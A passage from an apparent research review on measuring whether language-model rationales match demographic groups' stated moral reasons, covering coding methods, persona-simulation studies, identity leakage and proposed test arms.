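### Coding methods and their errors

The simplest method uses a dictionary that assigns words to foundations. Software counts the words, so a text with two care words, one fairness word and one authority word scores 50% care, 25% fairness and 25% authority. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result, but counting ignores context. "A fair amount of money" may count towards fairness, while "No child should go to bed hungry" may contain no listed word. A text without any listed words has no score and drops out, which is a particular problem for short answers. If members write a dozen words each and the model writes fifty, the members who remain may be the ones who moralize most.

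FrameAxis replaces the word count with a measure of meaning. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. For each foundation it averages the embeddings of virtue words such as "loyal" and of vice words such as "betray", and takes the difference as an axis. The intensity of foundation $m$ in a text is

$$I_m = \frac{\sum_j f_j\,(s_{j,m} - B_m)^2}{\sum_j f_j},$$

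where $f_j$ is how often word $j$ occurs, $s_{j,m}$ is its similarity to the axis and $B_m$ is a baseline similarity. Because of the square, words near either end of the axis raise the score. Suppose a text has one word with a similarity of 0.5 and three at a baseline of 0.1. Its intensity is 0.16 / 4 = 0.04. Four more baseline words would halve that to 0.02, so padding lowers the score even when the moral content stays the same.

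A trained classifier is a language model that has learned from texts people labelled by moral foundation. It can use context, but it also learns the labellers' mistakes. Zangari and colleagues report doubts about how reliable the labelled collections are. Many of these texts come from social media, so a classifier may do worse on survey answers.

Human coders understand more, but they also miss moral content. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an independent expert reviewed posts in which models had found much more moral content than human coders had, and agreed with the models in most cases. The review covered only these posts, so it can't show how often the models were wrong on others.

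Researchers usually report how far coders agree after allowing for chance. With two coders the common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both coders use the categories in the members' proportions from the example, they would agree on 26.5% of texts by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is 0.66. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do a similar job for more coders. Kappa can be low when one category is very common, even if the coders rarely disagree, which is why some researchers add a version that adjusts for this, as in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025).

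High agreement can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine people checked foundation labels a model had proposed and reached an alpha of 0.979. They only had to click "yes" to accept a label, so the figure may partly reflect their willingness to go along with suggestions.

Large language models can also do the coding, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 13 models and 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and most disagreements were over texts that the humans also disagreed on. But in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), the average kappa between two models was 0.233, compared with 0.573 between people. The gap was widest on the easiest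 feature, whether people in a described ritual sang together, where kappa was 0.920 for human coders and 0.271 for models. A researcher would need to check a model coder on the texts being studied, separately for members' explanations and generated ones, because a model might recognise a foundation more easily in another model's tidy prose than in a hurried survey answer.

### Models given a political identity

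*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) used dictionaries to test whether a model's moral vocabulary changes with the political identity in its prompt. The study gave 3,000 short scenarios of everyday behaviour to GPT-3, two versions of GPT-3.5 and Meta's OPT-30B. Each model justified a verdict on each scenario in about 50 words, once as a liberal and once as a conservative. The prompt also specified whether the behaviour was moral or immoral. Simmons scored the texts with three dictionaries, the smallest with 324 word stems and the largest with 3,270 words, and subtracted each foundation's share in the conservative text from its share in the liberal one.

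Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries give 60 comparisons. In 49 of them, the difference was in the expected direction, with "liberals" appealing more to care and fairness and "conservatives" more to loyalty, authority and sanctity. The other 11 differences were all under one percentage point. The overall pattern is clear, but the count overstates the strength of the evidence because the three dictionaries score the same texts and a rise in one foundation's share lowers the combined share of the others.

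The expected direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives came from earlier research on people. The comparison included no justifications written by liberals or conservatives themselves, so a model that made the difference several times larger than it really is would still have passed.

Simmons compared one GPT-3.5 model with human texts, but without any political identities. Several people had written about each situation, and Simmons averaged their use of each foundation. The model was generally further from that average than the individual writers were. Part of this gap arises because the average includes each writer's own text but not the model's. With five writers per situation, for example, a sixth person would appear about 22% further from the average than the five do.

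In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) checked the size of the differences as well as their direction, but used a questionnaire instead of written reasons. Münker had open models answer the standard moral foundations questionnaire as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, and compared the results with real respondents' scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average squared error was 0.67 for liberals and 0.97 for conservatives. The published example prompt lists options 0 to 5 but limits replies to 1 to 5, which may have added to the error. Even so, a model can get the direction of the differences right when it answers as a conservative and still be less accurate than when it answers as a liberal.

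*Framing the Narrative* (2026) extends Simmons's idea from moral vocabulary to political stance, and tests whether a model's answers move towards the politics signalled in a conversation. Seed answers about guns or abortion also signal politics, so a generator given them may produce the reasons typical of a party instead of inferring what the answers have in common.

### Comparisons with newer models

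*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) applied FrameAxis to justifications from more recent models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rated how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios and could add a comment explaining the rating. Models from xAI used less care and fairness language in these comments than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

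Compared with a national sample of Americans, the models in this study judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The human data consist only of ratings, so the results on language compare companies' models with one another, not with people. Most scenarios were also written to violate one particular foundation, so a comment could score highly on that foundation just by repeating the scenario.

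In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three human annotators and seven models judged each of 500 short moral cases. For three of the five types of case, they also chose their reasons from a fixed list, which for wrong actions contained ten principles such as harm, promise-keeping and respect. This avoids a separate coding step, though people might give other reasons if nobody showed them a list.

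Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of cases, but their reasons matched less well. Where annotators could pick several principles, the researchers measured the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of principles both annotators in a pair chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and justice, the overlap is 1/3.

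| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, wrong actions (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason, excuses (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason, fair treatment (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The models reach an overlap of 0.350, about a sixth below the 0.420 that two people reach. The last column seems to include four smaller open models, which probably lower the models' figure. More notably, the three frontier models agree closely with one another, so generating rationales with several of them would add less variety than adding a few people would.

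Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowness in free text. They used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in users' comments and models' justifications for 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. They grouped the mentions into 60 values, and the ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the users'. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the users'. The difference was smaller within a single dilemma, where diversity averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for users on a scale from 0 to 1. The five original foundations have no category for autonomy, so a researcher who coded these texts without adding a liberty category would miss the value that the models mention most.

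Xu and Malkin's survey appears to find the opposite, though it asked how drone operators should handle people's data, which is not mainly a moral question. The suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes, while the other answers covered one. They were also longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, and more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535 against 0.347. Both studies' results would fit if each model text lists several reasons, with much the same ones in every text, while each person gives one reason that varies from person to person.

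But some of the difference in themes may reflect differences between Mechanical Turk and Prolific users. By the published percentages, about 41 of the 46 suspected AI answers came from Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. About two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses. This could mean they were working together, which alone would make their answers more alike.

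If the pattern holds for groups, researchers should compare the number of reasons per text as well as the share of each concern. A rationale that lists cost, safety, animal welfare and tradition could match the group's overall shares very well even if hardly any member holds all four concerns.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) is probably the closest study to a companion test on groups. The researchers asked nine questions of 3,200 participants with 16 demographic identities, and prompted four models to answer as people with those identities. They found that the models misportrayed the groups and made their members seem more alike than they are. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the narrow range of reasons in Machidon and colleagues' results suggests that newer ones may do the same.

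### Whether members' stated reasons are a fair standard

All of this assumes that members' explanations are worth matching. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they did something. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their reasons from common beliefs about why anyone would act that way. A language model learns those common beliefs from human writing, so it could match members' explanations closely even when both are wrong.

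Haidt made a similar argument about morality in 2001, before he helped develop the theory behind the coding scheme. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) summarizes his view as quick intuition followed by rationalization. One of his examples is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, written to rule out any harm. People condemn the act immediately and then look for harms to cite. A coder would code these explanations as care, although the intuition behind them looks more like sanctity.

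People may construct their reasons after forming an opinion, so a match between generated and human justifications should not be treated as proof of what causes a group's opinions. This is a weaker objection to the test itself, which measures whether a rationale gives the reasons members would give. Machidon and colleagues take this position and call the reasons they compare "expressed moral grounds". In *PrimeX*, respondents' own explanations improved forecasts of their answers to related questions, so even reasons constructed afterwards can contain information about people's other views.

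*Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), by Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith, used surveys that included repeated interviews with the same people and found that political ideology predicted people's moral foundations. If people adopt a party's views first and its moral language later, a rationale about loyalty and authority may still predict well, but mostly through leakage, because it identifies the group as conservative. A researcher could check this by comparing people with the same ideology. If conservatives who mention sanctity answer other questions just like conservatives who mention fairness, the foundation adds no predictive information beyond the party label.

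The scheme may also suit some groups better than others. Simmons cites a 2016 study by Don Davis and colleagues in which the theory's predictions did not replicate well among Black Americans. Zangari and colleagues describe Swedish research in which five foundations fitted the data better than two or three, but still not very well. They also report problems with questionnaires in languages other than English. In Münker's study, the models' answers were slightly further from South Koreans' than from Americans', though this could be due to the models, the questionnaire or both.

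If members of a demographic group often give reasons that the five categories don't cover, coders will force those reasons into the nearest category or put them under "none", and an accurate rationale could look wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by building the categories from the texts, as Xu and Malkin did with their themes and Russo and colleagues did with their 60 values, but results from different studies then become harder to compare.

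### Four possible results

With a score from each test, a rationale can end up in one of four positions. The table gives the likeliest reading of each.

| | Matches members' reasons | Does not match members' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts other answers well** | It states reasons that members give and that bear on their other views | It helps forecasts but misdescribes the members, or leaks who they are |
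| **Predicts other answers badly** | It is faithful, but the reasons apply only to this question | It is probably wrong, if both measurements are sound |

Suppose a model explains retired farmers' opposition to laboratory meat by their loyalty to farming families. Suppose also that the farmers mention this loyalty themselves, and that a predictor who reads the model's explanation forecasts their views on food imports and farm subsidies well. This is the best available result, and it would justify using the explanation both to forecast the group's answers and to describe its reasons. It still would not show that loyalty caused the opposition.

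Now suppose the model's rationale is that the farmers find such meat unnatural, while their own explanations are about making a living. The rationale might still predict their answers on religion and abortion, because it suggests a conservative group. A pollster could use it, but a journalist who printed it as the farmers' view would misinform readers. The rationale could also be accurate, since the farmers may feel disgust but prefer to give a reason that sounds more respectable. To distinguish these two possibilities, a researcher could remove the phrases that hint at the group's politics and see whether the predictions get worse, or show the farmers several rationales and ask which one fits them.

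A rationale may match the farmers' words but predict their other answers badly. This could happen even with an accurate rationale if, as Converse argued, most people's opinions are only loosely connected. The predictor may also fail to draw the right conclusions from the rationale. Giving it the farmers' own explanations would help show whether the problem is in the generator. If those explanations don't improve the forecasts either, a better generator is unlikely to help.

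A rationale may fail both tests because the generator got the group wrong, which is the simplest explanation, but a good rationale could also fail both if there are only a handful of held-out questions and the kappa between coders is 0.3. Before blaming the generator, the researcher should run the farmers' own explanations through both tests, summarizing the explanations from half of the farmers and checking whether the summary matches the reasons the other half gave. If that summary also fails, the problem probably lies in the questions, the predictor or the coding.

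## What the predictor gets right without a rationale

A rationale that hints at a group's identity can lead to good forecasts even if its reasons are wrong. If a rationale explains a group's views on guns by saying that the members grow up hunting and go to church, a predictor may guess that they are conservative and forecast their views on taxes from that alone.

A text can reveal who the group is without stating any of its answers. This problem is separate from answer leakage, which *RORA* (2024) addresses by distinguishing the part of a rationale that gives away the answer from the rest.

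Survey answers also reveal identity, so leaving the group's name out of the generator's prompt does not solve the problem. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read a respondent's answers and infer 11 details, such as age, religion and party. On the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, 81% of its high-confidence guesses were correct. Descriptions of values seem to reveal identity too. That would explain why, in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, adding nationality to these descriptions had little effect, but adding it to demographic details or example answers had a large effect.

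### How much the group's name helps

Lee and colleagues also measured what a model can predict from a group's identity alone. Claude gave a probability for every answer, and the researchers averaged 30 forecasts for each group. The table shows the total variation distance between the averaged forecast and the group's real answers, so lower is better.

| Survey | No information | Country only | One group attribute |
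|---|---|---|---|
| GSS | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| OpinionQA, wave 26 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| OpinionQA, wave 29 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| SocSci210, first subset | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 |
| SocSci210, second subset | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 |

Adding "You are from USA" to the prompt improved the forecasts on four of the five surveys. Adding a group attribute, such as "You are Male", did better than adding the country on only two, by 0.009 each time. Much of what looks like knowledge of a group may therefore be knowledge of Americans in general. The condition without a rationale should mention the country, because otherwise a rationale gets credit for revealing that the respondents are American.

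Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, replaced the whole identity in the prompt. The study covered 169 groups from Pew surveys, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. If a model has useful information about a group, its forecast should be closer to the group's real answers when the prompt names that group than when it names another. With Mistral 7B, naming the right group reduced the Wasserstein distance by about 0.004 on average, compared with a total error of about 0.37. That is less than 2% of the error, compared with 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version. In one example, the answers of two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, but swapping the groups in the prompt moved the forecast by only 1.7 points.

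Robbani concludes that the model's answers hardly depend on identity. The average doesn't quite establish this, because it counts only movement towards the right answer. Forecasts that moved a long way, but in the wrong direction as often as the right one, would also average near zero. Either way, the group's name did little to improve this 2023 model's forecasts.

Mistral contained more information than its answers showed. Robbani trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict a group's opinions from Mistral's internal activity. The probe's forecasts were 22% to 30% closer to the survey than Mistral's own. But the probe could barely rank the groups on any particular question. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.02 to 0.07 with the survey's, although sampling error would have allowed a correlation above 0.8. Mistral's answers did about as badly, at 0.06 to 0.11.

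Newer models can respond to identity much more accurately. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models complete a 68-item questionnaire about work. They then changed one detail at a time. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, and real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. Changing education moved the answers by 0.33, while real employees with different education differed by 0.44, though only 15 respondents had stopped at secondary education. Changing gender moved the answers by 0.06, and the human sample showed no clear gender difference.

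In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), by contrast, simulated groups did no better than chance at reproducing which of two real groups favoured a position more on a Korean survey. They got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties. Of the 39 real differences larger than five points, which should be easier to reproduce, the simulation matched the direction of only 14 and reversed 19. Because results vary this much, a researcher has to measure how accurate a predictor is without a rationale for the groups and questions in the test.

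### Exaggerated and flattened differences

Models can also respond to identity too strongly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had two Claude and two Llama models simulate respondents to the GSS and to the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one answer per person, the typical gap between the most and least favourable groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.

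Some of this exaggeration comes from asking for a single answer. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a perfect forecaster who names the most likely answer will say "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second, turning a ten-point gap into a 100-point one. But the models also gave identity too much weight when they answered with probabilities, so the format explains only part of the exaggeration.

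*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found the same tendency in a comparison of 14,000 Europeans with simulated versions of themselves. Each simulated person was given 31 details about the real one, including country, age and 21 personal values. These details accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. In the simulated answers, the same details produced variation equal to 62% of the human total with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

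A rationale that reveals the group's identity to such a predictor can therefore raise its accuracy but worsen its log loss by making its forecasts too extreme.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, report the opposite problem, that models make different groups too similar. They chose pairs of groups that disagree strongly in human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, then correlated the size of each human disagreement with the distance between the simulated answers. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30.

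These correlations show that the models got the pattern of disagreement wrong, but not that they made the groups too similar. A model that doubled or halved every real difference would still have a perfect correlation. Choosing only pairs that disagree strongly also leaves less variation to correlate, which tends to lower the correlation. As the researchers added details to the descriptions, the average distance between a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal representations of different people fell from 14.4 to 5.9. This is more direct evidence that the model made people too similar, but the answers may not have converged as much as the representations did.

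"Flattening" can also mean that members of one group seem too much alike, which is compatible with exaggerated differences between groups. If a model gives every conservative one answer and every liberal another, it removes the disagreement within each group and widens the gap between them. Robbani's claims and those of Bhattacharyya and colleagues are about differences between groups, so they conflict with the findings that models exaggerate those differences. The studies used such different models, questions and measures that it is hard to say which result would hold for a new test.

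### Connections the predictor adds

A predictor also has its own ideas about which attitudes belong together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how strongly one variable is related to another through a third. Among the Lithuanian employees, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable attitudes to change went with a rise of 0.42 in engagement at work. A rise of one in engagement went with a rise of 0.39 in self-rated performance, allowing for attitudes. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance was therefore 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16. In five of the 37 models, the indirect effect was between 0.69 and 1.19.

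The two researchers also checked seven pathways that had no significant effect in the human data, and the models' answers showed significant effects on four of them. The analysis rests on correlations and can't establish causes, although such pathways are often described as causal. A sample of 263 employees could also miss a weak effect. Even so, the models' answers were more coherent than people's in other ways. For example, they barely distinguished between different aspects of engagement.

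In a rationale test, a predictor might read that a group dislikes change at work and infer that its members are disengaged and perform badly. Nothing in the text supports this inference, which comes from the predictor's own common-sense theory. If the theory happens to fit the group, the correct forecast raises the rationale's score anyway. But the forecast will often be wrong if people's opinions are as loosely connected as Converse argued, and an accurate rationale may then score poorly.

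### What simple statistics can do

Some questions are easy to forecast without a language model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic details, and trained standard statistical models on those details.

| Survey | Lookup table | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| World Values Survey | 38.8% | 27.7% |

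A logistic regression did even better on the GSS, with 62.2%. No language model, including the larger ones, beat the strongest of these baselines at forecasting individuals.

The comparison favours the baselines because they had half of the real respondents' answers to the same questions, while the language models had none. It shows that a language model is a poor replacement for survey data when the data exist. Nobody can build the lookup table for a question that no survey has included, and a rationale would be most useful for such questions.

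Robbani's simplest baseline forecasts a group's answers by averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question, using no information about the group itself. For groups defined by age and party, its error was 0.133, compared with 0.300 for Mistral's own answers. Knowing how people in general answer the question therefore helped far more than Mistral's use of the group's identity.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical model that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers correlate. They fitted it to the 163 employees the language models did not simulate. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overall similarity to the human data, the copula scored 0.82 and the best language model 0.81. The real answers of the 100 employees the language models did simulate scored 0.89.

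When a question has no existing answers, a baseline can use the question's wording. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, turned each possible answer into a sentence and picked the one closest in meaning to something the respondent had already said. They compared this baseline with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on two surveys about vehicles. On a survey about automated driving, all three models beat the baseline, whether they had 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. On a survey about light electric vehicles, no model had a clear advantage with 20% of the answers, or about four out of 21.

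The first survey's data are public, so the models may have seen them in training, while the second dataset is not online. Whatever the reason for the difference, a predictor could use a rationale in the same shallow way, by matching its wording to the options in the held-out question.

### The arms a group test needs

To separate these explanations, the same predictor should answer the same held-out questions in several arms.

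| Arm | What the predictor reads | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| No information | The question and the country | The starting point |
| Group name | The name, such as "Americans over 65" | What the predictor already associates with the group |
| Rationale only | The generated text | The combined effect of reasons and leakage |
| Cues removed | The text without signs of identity | What the remaining reasons contribute |
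| Another group's rationale | A text about a different group's view on the same seed question | What any text of this kind contributes |
| Seed answers | The answers behind the rationale | Whether the text preserves their information |
| Statistical baseline | No language model is involved | How easy the questions are |

Two statistical baselines are worth running. The first, the wording baseline, uses only the seed answers, so it is a fair comparison for the rationale. The second, the average of other groups' answers, uses data the predictor doesn't have, so it is better for gauging how much the group differs from the others.

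Lee and colleagues come closest to running these arms on real groups. They wrote descriptions of individual respondents from 80% of the GSS questions, then used the descriptions to forecast the groups' answers to the other 20%. With 30 descriptions per group, the error was lower than with the group attribute alone in all three runs (0.111 against 0.131, 0.139 against 0.147, and 0.153 against 0.169). But the generator that wrote the descriptions also had each respondent's true demographic details. The descriptions could have helped by revealing that a group's members were mostly religious or mostly Democrats, and no arm removed such cues.

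The same study contains an accidental version of the arm with another group's rationale. When the generator had to guess respondents' demographics, it put some descriptions in the wrong group, such as a woman's among the men's. Sorting the descriptions by true demographics reduced the error in all 12 comparisons between surveys, by 0.004 to 0.025. The predictor therefore did better with descriptions from the right group, but the improvement could come from identity as easily as from values.

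### A ten-point gain that is mostly identity

Suppose that a test produces these invented results:

| Arm | Accuracy | Gain over no information |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 45% | – |
| Group name | 54% | 9 points |
| Rationale only | 55% | 10 points |
| Cues removed | 47% | 2 points |

A study that ran only the first and third arms would show that the rationale improved accuracy by ten points, but not that the group's name, which contains no reasons, improved it by nine. The similar gains don't prove that the rationale worked by revealing the name, since different kinds of information could help by similar amounts. But removing the identity cues eliminates eight of the ten points. Together, these results suggest that the predictor mostly recognised the group and relied on what it already associated with it.

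Another arm with both the name and the rationale would help confirm this. If accuracy stays near 55%, the two contain much the same information. If it rises to 62%, each adds something the other lacks, and the rationale is more useful than its score alone would indicate.

The remaining two points may be due to chance. Suppose exactly one of the two arms is right on 50 of 500 held-out questions. If the edited rationale is right on 30 of these and the arm with no information on 20, the difference is two points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Adding groups reduces this error less than adding questions, because groups such as women and Democrats share many members.

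If the two-point gain is real, the next check is to give the predictor another group's rationale, edited in the same way. If accuracy still rises to 47%, the gain comes from something both texts contain, such as a hint about what makes the subject controversial. If accuracy stays at 45%, the gain probably comes from the group's own reasons.

Deleting the group's name isn't enough to remove the cues. Suchecki and Florès took the personas of 1,000 people and removed the three details that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answer to each question. This removed about half the variation the personas had produced. The model relied more on a few of the remaining details, but they made up for only 14% to 19% of the deleted ones' contribution. When the researchers deleted only the most influential detail, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Anyone running the test should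 therefore have another model guess the group from the edited text and check whether it does better than chance.

### When the cue is the reason

One objection is that a group's identity can be part of its reasons. Some people oppose abortion because they believe God gives each person a soul at conception. Any reader of that sentence will guess that the group is religious, but deleting the sentence also removes the reason. The drop from 55% to 47% could therefore come from losing a true explanation rather than a label.

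In such cases, the edited text gives a low estimate of what the reasons contribute, and the full text gives a high one. In the example, the reasons add between two and ten points. The group's name doesn't narrow this range much, because a predictor that reads "evangelicals" may base its forecast on what it has already learned about evangelicals' beliefs. The forecast would then depend on the group's real reasons even though the rationale didn't have to supply them.

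One way to reduce the leakage is to reword the reason instead of deleting it. "They believe that a human life begins at conception and that ending it is killing" no longer mentions God, and it still bears on research with embryos. But it still suggests a religious group, so some leakage remains.

A better remedy is to keep the identity fixed and change the reason. For example, two texts could both say that Catholics oppose the death penalty, one because every life is sacred and the other because courts sometimes convict innocent people. The first reason implies opposition to assisted dying, while the second has little bearing on it. Since both texts name the group, any difference between the predictor's forecasts must come from the reasons. The false reason has to be about as plausible and as long as the original, or the predictor may give it less weight.

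The researcher can also separately examine questions where a group departs from its stereotype. The group's name should mislead the predictor on these questions, so a rationale that corrects the forecast adds information beyond the group's identity. The researcher should choose the questions using a different predictor's errors. If the researcher used the name-only arm's errors instead, some of which are due to chance, almost any added text would seem to improve the forecasts.
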